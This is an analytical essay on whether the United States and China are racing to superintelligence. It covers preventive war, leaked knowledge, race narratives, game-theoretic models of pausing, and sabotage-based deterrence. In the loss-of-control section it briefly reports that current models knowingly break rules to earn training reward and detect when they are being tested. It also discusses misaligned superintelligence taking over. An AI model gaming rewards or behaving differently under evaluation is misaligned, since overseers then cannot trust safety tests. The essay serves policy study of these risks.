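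Uncertainty about who is ahead adds to the danger. Two countries may both expect to win a war if they judge the same AI systems differently, or if one has secretly broken into the other's networks. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Brundage, sees this uncertainty as a reason to go faster. She thinks the period before human-level AI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments can easily misjudge each other. She argues that a quick and fairly open race would shorten that period, and that the resulting AI could help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate.

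Kreps and the critics of racing are partly talking about different kinds of risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes dangers that build up the longer a situation lasts from dangers that come with each step out of it. The danger of misjudging a rival builds up during an uncertain period, so shortening that period reduces it. Losing control of a new, more capable system is a danger at each step, and hurrying makes it worse. If every new generation of AI carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, ten generations would carry about an 18% chance. If haste doubled the figure to 4%, the total would be about 34%, however quickly the ten generations passed.

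Kreps's proposal also depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments and companies can see each other's test results and roughly how much compute each is using, but concedes that a country that opened up while its rival stayed secret could be at a disadvantage. A race makes that disadvantage harder to avoid, so the fast and open route she favours is probably the one a race is least likely to take.

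### Attacking before the rival pulls away

A country makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be too strong later. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count such attacks among the main dangers of a race, especially if the leader cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others.

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* found that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also found that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. An attack could therefore come from the winner as well as from a desperate loser, so winning the race would not end the danger.

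Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists four factors that RAND considers in judging whether a government would attack a rival: what kind of shift in power it expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether it thinks conflict is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Many American arguments for racing rest on the same beliefs. American leaders give Chinese leaders a little more reason to fear an American victory each time they repeat that whoever wins AI wins everything.

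The strongest reason for China and the United States not to attack each other is that both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over research that looks harmless from outside, particularly as many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might also fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* replies that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would be unreliable, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Governments could lower the risk further by spreading out their data centres and protecting them better, as the RAND report recommends.

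These reasons are strong today, but they would weaken if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. War is more likely to start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would make any crisis over China's claim to the island more dangerous, even if neither government had planned a preventive attack.

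The temptation to attack rises when one country seems about to pull far ahead and falls if the other catches up, so it does not grow steadily with each round. A close race therefore gives both countries less reason to attack, but more reason to neglect safety. A large American lead would leave room for safety work, but it would also give China more to fear.

### How likely is loss of control?

The case against racing would be much weaker if AI were unlikely to escape human control, and researchers disagree widely about how likely that is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which 40% of the AI researchers gave at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. These are opinions about whether such systems will exist, and they don't measure how often people would fail to stop them. There is some evidence from current models, which sometimes knowingly break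 rules to earn a reward in training and can often tell when somebody is testing them. This makes safety tests less reliable, but nobody can say how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to make their argument less dependent on the risk of losing control of AI. They point out that a government could misuse an AI it fully controls, that preventive war requires only a fear of being dominated, and that people might gradually hand over so much to AI that they could no longer take it back. If AI proves easy to control, misuse may become more likely, because the systems will do whatever their owners want.

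How much the risk of losing control should count against racing also depends on how bad that outcome would be compared with defeat. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing raised the chance of losing control from 5% to 10% but cut the chance of Chinese domination from 30% to 15%. Racing would be worthwhile only if losing control were less than three times as bad as Chinese domination. RAND has built a formal model of this kind of choice between the advantage of being first and the perceived risks. Anyone who expects loss of control to mean human extinction would reject racing at these odds, while anyone who thinks racing adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk might well favor it.

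The answer changes again if US restraint makes China more likely to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each country a score of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone also gets 3, because they doubt it would gain a decisive advantage, and one that holds back alone gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet on these scores racing never leaves a country worse off than holding back, whatever its rival does, so a US government that treated China's choice as fixed would still have reason to race.

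Their case therefore depends on how much American choices influence China's. They argue that an American race would help convince China that it must race too, and they decline to say what the United States should do if it were certain that China would race regardless. They intend the scores only as a ranking. But if we take the scores literally and assume that an American race would make a Chinese one certain, American restraint would be the better choice as long as it gave more than a one-in-three chance that China would hold back.

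## The case that there is no race, or that talk of one creates it

Critics of the race story make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI is the wrong kind of thing to race for, because it is a general-purpose technology with no finish line. The second is that China's leaders are not pursuing superintelligence, and the third is that Americans who believe in a race are creating one. Each could be true without the others. China might have no interest in superintelligence even if there were a finish line, and a false belief in a race could start a dangerous competition whether or not "race" is a good name for it.

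### A technology with no finishing line

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre objects to the phrase "arms race". He thinks AI resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine more than a missile. He applies a test from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 counted a build-up as an arms race only if both rivals' military spending was growing abnormally fast. Wallace considered growth of 4% to 5% a year above inflation normal, while in an arms race it exceeded 10% and sometimes reached 20% to 25%. The US military spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget, which was far too little to make its total spending grow that fast.

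This test is so strict that the US–Soviet nuclear race, which Scharre names as a classic case, would also fail it over the whole period from 1947 to 1973. By Jennings's figures, American and Soviet military spending grew by only about 6% a year in that time. Total spending can also grow slowly while one kind of weapon grows rapidly. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu reports in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) that the Pentagon's yearly budget request for AI, a narrower measure than Scharre's, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year from a small base.

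Military AI could therefore be an arms race even if AI as a whole is not. Scharre comes close to accepting this. He calls the military competition a security dilemma, and he thinks armies could enter an "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, as when predators and prey keep evolving to outrun each other.

A general-purpose technology can also shift the balance of power more than any weapon. Scharre's own example is industrialisation, which had no finishing line but still did China great harm because it industrialised late. In 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62% and China's was 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

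In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue that a country could win the AI race for good only by using its lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or frighten it into permanent submission. They want politicians who intend any of these to say so. The space race, by contrast, had a clear end, when Americans planted a flag on the Moon. This argument is a good answer to anyone who promises that the AI race will end, but it does less to show that the competition can't reinforce itself, because ordinary arms races have no clear end either.

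### Knowledge that leaks

Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader who speeds up helps its followers speed up too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

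Followers also hire the leader's researchers, steal its files and distil its models. And they pay less because they arrive later. Abiri reports that matching OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

The o1 case is less clear-cut than it looks. Researchers had long suspected that extra reasoning time would help, and four months is little time to start from scratch, so DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea. The clue also came from a product launch, and except to spies, a company that used its best model only in-house would reveal much less.

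*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a model that helps show how much a leak matters. Each month, the follower makes progress of its own and closes a fixed share of its gap to the leader. In a simplified version, the leader advances at a steady pace v, the follower alone would advance at pace u, and the share of the gap closed each month is d. The gap grows by v − u each month and shrinks by d times its size, so it settles at (v − u)/d. After that, the follower advances at the same pace as the leader.

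Suppose the follower closes 10% of the gap each month and would manage half the leader's original pace alone. These figures are invented, but they show what happens once the gap has settled:

| | Leader's pace | Follower's pace alone | Follower's lag | How long the leader could halt and stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.5 | 5 months | 7 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 months | 14 months |
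| Both double their pace | 2 | 1 | 5 months | 7 months |

Arbel and Tokson are right that a faster leader speeds up the follower. When only the leader tries harder, the follower still ends up moving twice as fast as before. The leader also gets further ahead, so it does gain from going faster, but with a 10% leak the follower never settles more than ten months behind, whatever the leader's pace. If the follower doubles its own efforts in reply, the leader gains nothing and both reach dangerous systems sooner.

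A leak speeds up the follower, but it makes the race self-reinforcing only if the leader watches the follower's progress and speeds up in response.

Arbel and Tokson give two exceptions where knowledge hardly leaks, stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Leads in both have lasted for decades because they depend on enormous investment, industrial capacity and skills that people learn on the job and can't easily write down. The second exception complicates their argument because AI runs on those chips. A follower may learn a new method within months and still lack the compute to use it on the leader's scale. They answer that o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories can both copy and innovate. How long an American lead lasts therefore depends a good deal on how much of it comes from compute.

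Self-improving AI is the hardest case for them, because a small lead could compound. They reply that the lead would last only if the returns to self-improvement were exponential, and most technologies show diminishing returns. They also argue that hardware and electricity would eventually hold the leader back. Rendall and colleagues think self-improvement may already be in its early stages, because so much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents.

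Even a short lead could matter if progress were fast enough. Suppose a follower learns only through the 10% leak. If the leader's capabilities double every year, the follower settles about eight months behind, and the leader is about 1.6 times as capable. If they double every month, the follower is only three months behind, but the leader is eight times as capable. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese laboratories would probably follow an American superintelligence closely, and the United States would be unlikely to keep a monopoly unless its advantage was immediately decisive. Leaks shorten a lead, but the leader might still have time to use it.

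### Who promotes the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that China isn't in the race Americans describe. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that human-level AI is close, and that China's leaders mainly want AI to modernise the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do see a race to human-level AI, but between American companies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees, and sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

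*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu and two colleagues, traces how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China. Much of the evidence appeared in Liu's article for Transformer. In 2018, during a scandal over users' data, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told the Senate that restricting uses such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a Californian bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the White House's AI Action Plan, and cited the need to beat China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

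Others gained more directly. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. During the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Shortly after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres. By May 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion.

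People have also used the story of a race to defend opposite policies, as Anthropic and Nvidia do on selling chips to China. "Beating China" may have become a label for whatever a company already wanted, or the two companies may sincerely believe in the rivalry and disagree about how to win it.

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, especially when the people making it know more than the public does. It does not make the claim false, and Liu accepts that some promoters are sincere. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. The "missile gap" that alarmed Americans in the late 1950s was a Soviet lead that did not exist. Liu's article also has an interested backer, which it discloses. Transformer's main funder financed two of the research organisations that, on Liu's account,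 shaped President Biden's chip controls. The article is somewhat more credible because it criticises those controls.

The story of an AI race began in 2017, when China's government raised American fears by announcing that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. But a country can want to lead an industry without seeking a decisive advantage over its rivals.

### Could China be racing quietly?

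Liu points out that AI+, China's main national AI plan, never mentions human-level AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Official wording is weak evidence, though, because a government that wanted superintelligence might hide that goal, as the United States hid the Manhattan Project. Abiri thinks Beijing promotes responsible AI in public while keeping its rules flexible enough for Chinese developers to keep moving fast.

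Liu notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, which a serious state effort would require. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear race. This is better evidence than the wording of plans, because a large programme is harder to hide than an intention. But it counts only against a state-run programme. The US government hasn't centralised American compute either, and people don't generally take that as evidence that American companies aren't racing.

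Chinese companies could do the same, and some have begun to state the same goals. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build human-level AI, and Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is therefore much stronger as a description of China's leaders up to early 2026 than as a prediction of what they will do next.

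### How a mistaken belief could come true

Suppose American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing to superintelligence. They restrict chip sales, drop rules that slow their own companies and hurry AI into the armed forces. Chinese leaders don't know that a mistaken belief prompted these actions, which look much like a bid for dominance. They conclude that AI matters more than they had thought, or that relying on American chips is dangerous, and start a large AI programme. American intelligence agencies detect it and report that China is racing, which is now true.

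Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", meaning one that comes true through the actions it inspires. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, contains the same warning. Scharre describes a partial precedent from the First World War, when Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both armies suffered as a result, and neither gained a significant advantage.

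There is a little evidence that American talk has this effect in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This one remark doesn't show that Chinese policy changed, but it suggests that talk of a race can reduce the influence of the people best placed to prevent one.

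A belief can start a race only if each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the outcomes in Jervis's ranking are scored from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, racing beats restraint by one point in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the rival does, so a false rumour about the rival doesn't change which choice is better. In a trust dilemma, the same scoring makes restraint the better choice as long as the rival is more likely than not to hold back. A story that lowered an American president's estimate of that chance from 60% to 40% would make racing look better, and Chinese leaders would then have good reason to expect less restraint from the United States.

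A false alarm might do damage even after people discover the mistake. In a race that settles, it raises both arsenals only while somebody believes it, but in an unstable race the buildup can continue afterward. In the earlier example, two contented countries had a balance point of 50 units each, and both disarmed if they started at 40. If a scare led each to add 15 units, both would pass the balance point and keep arming without limit, even after everyone knew the scare was baseless.

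Believing in a race can also do harm even if the rival never responds. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of a race is itself risky because people who think they are racing take fewer precautions. Lesser pressure can have the same effect. Scharre writes that managers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition in order to meet a funding deadline. The same condition later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers.

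### Telling a false alarm from an early warning

If China does have a large state programme to build superintelligence in a few years, people who warned of a race will say they were right, and so will people who warned that talking about a race would cause one. Both groups predicted the programme, so its existence can't settle the argument.

The timing of China's expansion would help show whether early warnings of a race were correct or helped create one. If China had begun in earnest before the main American moves, or kept expanding while the United States did little, the warnings would look correct. If each Chinese expansion followed new American controls or announcements, the belief in a race would more likely be a cause. But the same sequence would appear if China were learning from American work rather than reacting out of fear. DeepSeek may have followed o1 simply because o1 worked,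 in which case more careful American language would have made no difference.

The reasons Chinese officials gave each other would be better evidence. Internal papers would support Arbel and Tokson if they justified the spending by pointing to an American bid for dominance, but not if they cited economic growth or an ageing population. Such papers rarely become public while a rivalry lasts. What China built would also be a clue. A government afraid of losing access to American technology would put its money into chips first, while one that had wanted superintelligence all along would probably use whatever chips it had for its largest models.

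The best test would be to change American behaviour and see whether China's behaviour changes too. Loosening chip controls is a poor test because it may make China less afraid but also give it more compute. A law that slowed American companies, or several years without official talk of dominance, would give a clearer result, though supporters of racing would consider the experiment too risky.

It also matters whether the warnings were true when people gave them. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If there was no such project in 2017, a Chinese project launched in 2027 would not show that Altman had been right. Ten years of American policy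 based on similar claims might be part of the reason China launched it.

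## The case that self-interest can stop a race

Even if the United States and China are racing, or soon will be, either might stop out of self-interest. In Richardson's equations, the main brake on a country's arming is the cost of its own arms. AI adds another brake, because a country that loses control of its AI suffers along with everyone else. If its leaders fear that enough, they might hold back.

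Researchers have mostly studied this idea with game theory, by working out what each side would choose if both pursued their own interests. They disagree about whether fear of catastrophe is enough to stop a race or the rivals must also trust each other. Much of the disagreement is about whether one country holding back makes a catastrophe less likely if its rival carries on.

### An early model

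*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) sets out the model that later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and each chooses how safe to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with a skill of 1.5 and complete safety scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with a skill of 1 that has cut its safety to 0.4 and scores 0.6.

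The winner's level of safety equals the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 point if it builds an AI that works, 0 if there is a disaster, and from 0 to 1 if a rival succeeds. The more hostile the teams are, the less a team gets when a rival succeeds. At full enmity it gets 0, which makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Knowing more can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum skill of 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows its own skill or the other's, and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a weak team knows it can win only by taking risks. If each knows both skills, the chance is 42%. The leading team can then see how close the runner-up is, and it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. The chance of disaster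 is 10% when the lead is 0.9 and 90% when it is 0.1.

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nobody's skill, including their own. But if teams already know their own skill, learning their rivals' sometimes lowers the risk. With half the enmity and a maximum skill of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own skill and 67% if they know everyone's.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to total ignorance because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true of companies that compare their models on the same public tests.

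The main argument for self-interested restraint is already in the model. Lowering enmity always reduces the risk of disaster, and the teams do not have to like each other, because low enmity here means only that a disaster would be much worse than coming second.

### Would each side rather nobody raced?

People often defend racing by saying that if we don't build it, they will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

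Katzke and Futerman assume, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. If they are right, preventive attack, loss of control and a seizure of power at home also become more dangerous, and a country has to avoid all three to gain anything from racing. They therefore conclude that a country would prefer that nobody race.

They illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with scores. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

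The scores are invented, and the conclusion holds only if governments value mutual restraint more than racing alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments care above all about survival. A government that wanted global dominance for its own sake might prefer to race alone, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Even a government that cares only about survival may decide to build superintelligence. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so building is safer. Holding back would be safer if the United States put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, so its estimate of what China will do can matter as much as its estimate of the risk of losing control.

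Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out exactly where one game turns into the other. Each of two countries chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. Being first to human-level AI is worth A and being second is worth B. A country at the normal pace has a chance x of beating one that accelerates, where x is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

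(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma, which they call a coordination game, if c is larger.

Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and that accelerating against a rival at the normal pace raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 90%. That increase is worth 32, which is 40% of the 80-point difference between first and second. If the shared harm from accelerating is below 32, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is above 32, each will keep to the normal pace as long as the other does.

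In this model, it never makes sense for a country to hold back while its rival accelerates, however much harm the race would do. The country would suffer that harm anyway, so it may as well try to be first. Fear of the harm can make a pause possible, but the two countries still have to trust each other.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance each round that human-level AI arrives. Until it does, both earn money from ordinary AI. Suppose accelerating brings an advantage of 32 at a cost of 14, for a net gain of 18. If the chance of human-level AI is 10% each round, a fixed policy of restraint is worthwhile only if the normal pace earns at least 2 points more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the normal pace has to earn at least 18 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as both countries come to expect human-level AI soon. The normal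 pace may not earn more at all, since better models attract customers.

A threat to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats can also support restraint. The threat works only if each country can tell when the other has cheated, and it works best when human-level AI is still far off.

### A worked example

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further and find that a country may do better to pause even while its rival races. The game below is a simplified illustration that follows their formulas.

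Two evenly matched countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that pauses gives up speed for maximum safety, but it can still win. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a racer beats a pauser 90% of the time. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. If the winner raced, 15% of the time it causes a catastrophe that does harm C to both countries.

A country that races alone has a 76.5% chance of a safe win (90% of 85%) and a 13.5% chance of causing a catastrophe (90% of 15%). The other payoffs follow in the same way:

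| | Payoff to the country | If C = 1 | If C = 10 | If C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.63 | −0.59 | −3.29 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.28 | −1.08 | −4.08 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.1 − 0.135C | −0.04 | −1.25 | −3.95 |

If the rival pauses, racing raises a country's chance of a safe win by 26.5 percentage points, from 50% to 76.5%, and the chance of catastrophe from zero to 13.5%. Racing is then worthwhile if C is less than 26.5/13.5, or about 2.

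If the rival races, racing too raises the country's chance of a safe win by 32.5 percentage points, from 10% to 42.5%. It raises the chance of catastrophe by only 1.5 points, from 13.5% to 15%, because the rival would probably have won and caused most of that danger anyway. Racing is worthwhile in this case unless C is more than 32.5/1.5, or about 22.

When C is below about 2, racing is always best and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 2 and 22, each country does best to copy the other, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above about 22, pausing is always best, and the race stops even if neither country trusts the other.

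C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than a safe defeat, on a scale where the gap between winning and losing is 1. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as human extinction would set C at zero and race, while someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse would easily set it above 22.

In the middle range, the trust a country needs in its rival to justify pausing falls quickly as C rises. If C is 3, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to pause. If C is 10, a 14% chance is enough.

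Roussel and colleagues find a range in which pausing is always best, and Abraham and colleagues do not, because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from. In Roussel's model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful country prevents a catastrophe whenever it wins. In Abraham's model, the damage is done as soon as anyone accelerates. Roussel's assumption fits the danger of losing control of the first superintelligence, provided the race ends there. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that it might not, since a reckless loser could build a second system later. A careful country's win would then do much less to prevent a catastrophe, which would weaken the case for pausing unilaterally.

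*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, using a model in which competitors also choose when to deploy. Under a range of conditions called the "suicide region", rational competitors deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. Greater shared risk widens this region instead of deterring them.

Similarly, in the worked example, once C is above about 2.8, two racing countries each expect to do worse than if they had safely lost, yet neither will stop alone until C passes 22. Pausing together is stable throughout this range, so the countries are stuck only as long as each expects the other to race. A Lowy Institute commentary concludes that countries in this position cannot rely on trust and must change the game itself, which is too pessimistic for this example.

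### What would make a country pause

The thresholds of 2 and 22 come from the numbers in the example, and they move a long way when those numbers change:

| Change to the example | Racing always best if C is below | Pausing always best if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 | 22 |
| A hurried winner causes catastrophe 5% of the time | 7.9 | 75 |
| A hurried winner causes catastrophe 30% of the time | 0.5 | 8.3 |
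| The loser still gets 0.3 if the winner's AI is safe | 1.1 | 15 |
| A racer beats a pauser only 60% of the time | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The last row matters most because it shows that even a mild fear of catastrophe is enough to make a country pause if haste hardly improves its chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues link the benefit of haste to uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When they raise their measure of uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2, a racer's chance of beating an equally able pauser falls from 82% to 68%. Uncertainty therefore favours restraint here, as it usually does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

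Anything that makes winning less valuable also weakens the incentive to race, such as knowledge leaking quickly and the loser soon sharing the benefits. Talk of a decisive advantage strengthens that incentive by making winning seem more valuable.

The 15% risk is a rough estimate. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. They also assume that pausing removes the danger completely, which makes pausing look better than it probably is.

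A moderate lead makes a mutual pause harder, because the country behind has more to gain by racing. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both countries made the same choice. It has little to gain from racing against a rival that pauses, so it will match a pause if C is above about 0.2. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 69% by racing alone, so it will match a pause only if C is above about 3.7, compared with 2 for evenly matched countries.

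A leader who is very far ahead may pause even though the follower keeps racing. If the leader would win 95% of the time on equal terms, this happens when C is between about 1.3 and 4.6. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. Their other three outcomes are Preemption, where both race; Trust, where both racing and both pausing are stable; and Safe Harmony, where both pause. They associate Preemption with rivals who are nearly level, but under their own formulas a moderate lead can make it more likely.

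An American lead may therefore make a pause more attractive to the United States but not to China. For China to pause too, it would have to fear a catastrophe enough to give up its chance of catching up.

### Do leaders hold these beliefs?

Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a serious danger. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That October, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and the next month 28 countries signed a declaration in Britain that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. In an October 2025 poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

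This is good evidence about researchers and voters, but much weaker about the people now in charge. Most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and the American government has changed since. Trump has rejected putting brakes on AI, and Hegseth thinks moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. In the worked example's terms, both talk as if C were low or haste added little danger.

Xi Jinping's view is harder to know. If China's leaders doubt that human-level AI is close, as most of their influential advisers reportedly do, they have little reason either to race for superintelligence or to fear it. That doubt may restrain them for now, but if they changed their minds, they could start racing before they began to worry about losing control.

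A pause also depends on what each government thinks the other believes. Suppose both countries set C at 10, but one puts the chance that a hurried winner causes a catastrophe at 1% and the other puts it at 15%. The first country races whatever the second does. The second would pause if the first did, but it expects the first to race, so it races too.

Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries see the risk the same way. They admit this may be false and conclude that cooperation would require common knowledge of the danger. Each government would have to know that the other was worried, and that the other knew it was worried too. A US president who was privately frightened but kept promising to win would give China no reason to hold back.

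Governments also don't make decisions the way one person does. Roussel and colleagues note that an American party trying to keep power over a four-year election cycle may make choices that hurt the country in the long run. Companies add to the pressure. When campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion in investment. The institute said that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong objection to stopping alone when C is low, but it doesn't show that China would refuse to stop too.

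### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If leaders fear each other more than they fear AI, a threat from a rival might stop them even if the prospect of catastrophe does not. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-off game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each sabotages the other. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the same hostility can lead to restraint.

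"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war if both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, each country keeps the ability to damage the other's AI projects, for instance by secretly spoiling a model's training or destroying a data centre. A government tempted to seek dominance would expect its rival to sabotage the project, and so would not try.

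Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, break the argument into steps. The first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world. Its rival would rather risk war than let that happen, and the leading country would rather slow down than fight. Both therefore settle for slower progress, even if neither believes that anyone would lose control of AI.

In the worked example, the threat of sabotage would make racing alone less rewarding. When C is 1, a country gains by racing alone because a racer beats a pauser 90% of the time. If sabotage cut that figure below about 71%, each country would do better to pause as long as the other did.

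Fear of losing control of AI could also strengthen the threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that a misaligned superintelligence might take over. A rival could therefore have reason to stop an American project even if it trusted America's intentions.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons works. A missile attack is unmistakable, and the victim can usually tell who launched it, but AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Retaliation with surviving nuclear weapons is also almost certain to do terrible damage, whereas sabotage may only delay a project until its owner repairs the data centre or moves the work elsewhere.

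Another difference is that nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has already begun, while sabotage requires a government to attack first, in peacetime, over research that most people consider legitimate. The victim might then retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China's leaders would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, their threat to sabotage an American project is not credible.

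Supporters reply that countries can agree on a line, and they propose drawing it at fully autonomous AI research. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* distinguishes this from today's research, in which people use AI as an assistant. A supporter who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that a fully autonomous project would probably take months and that a rival could detect and disrupt it.

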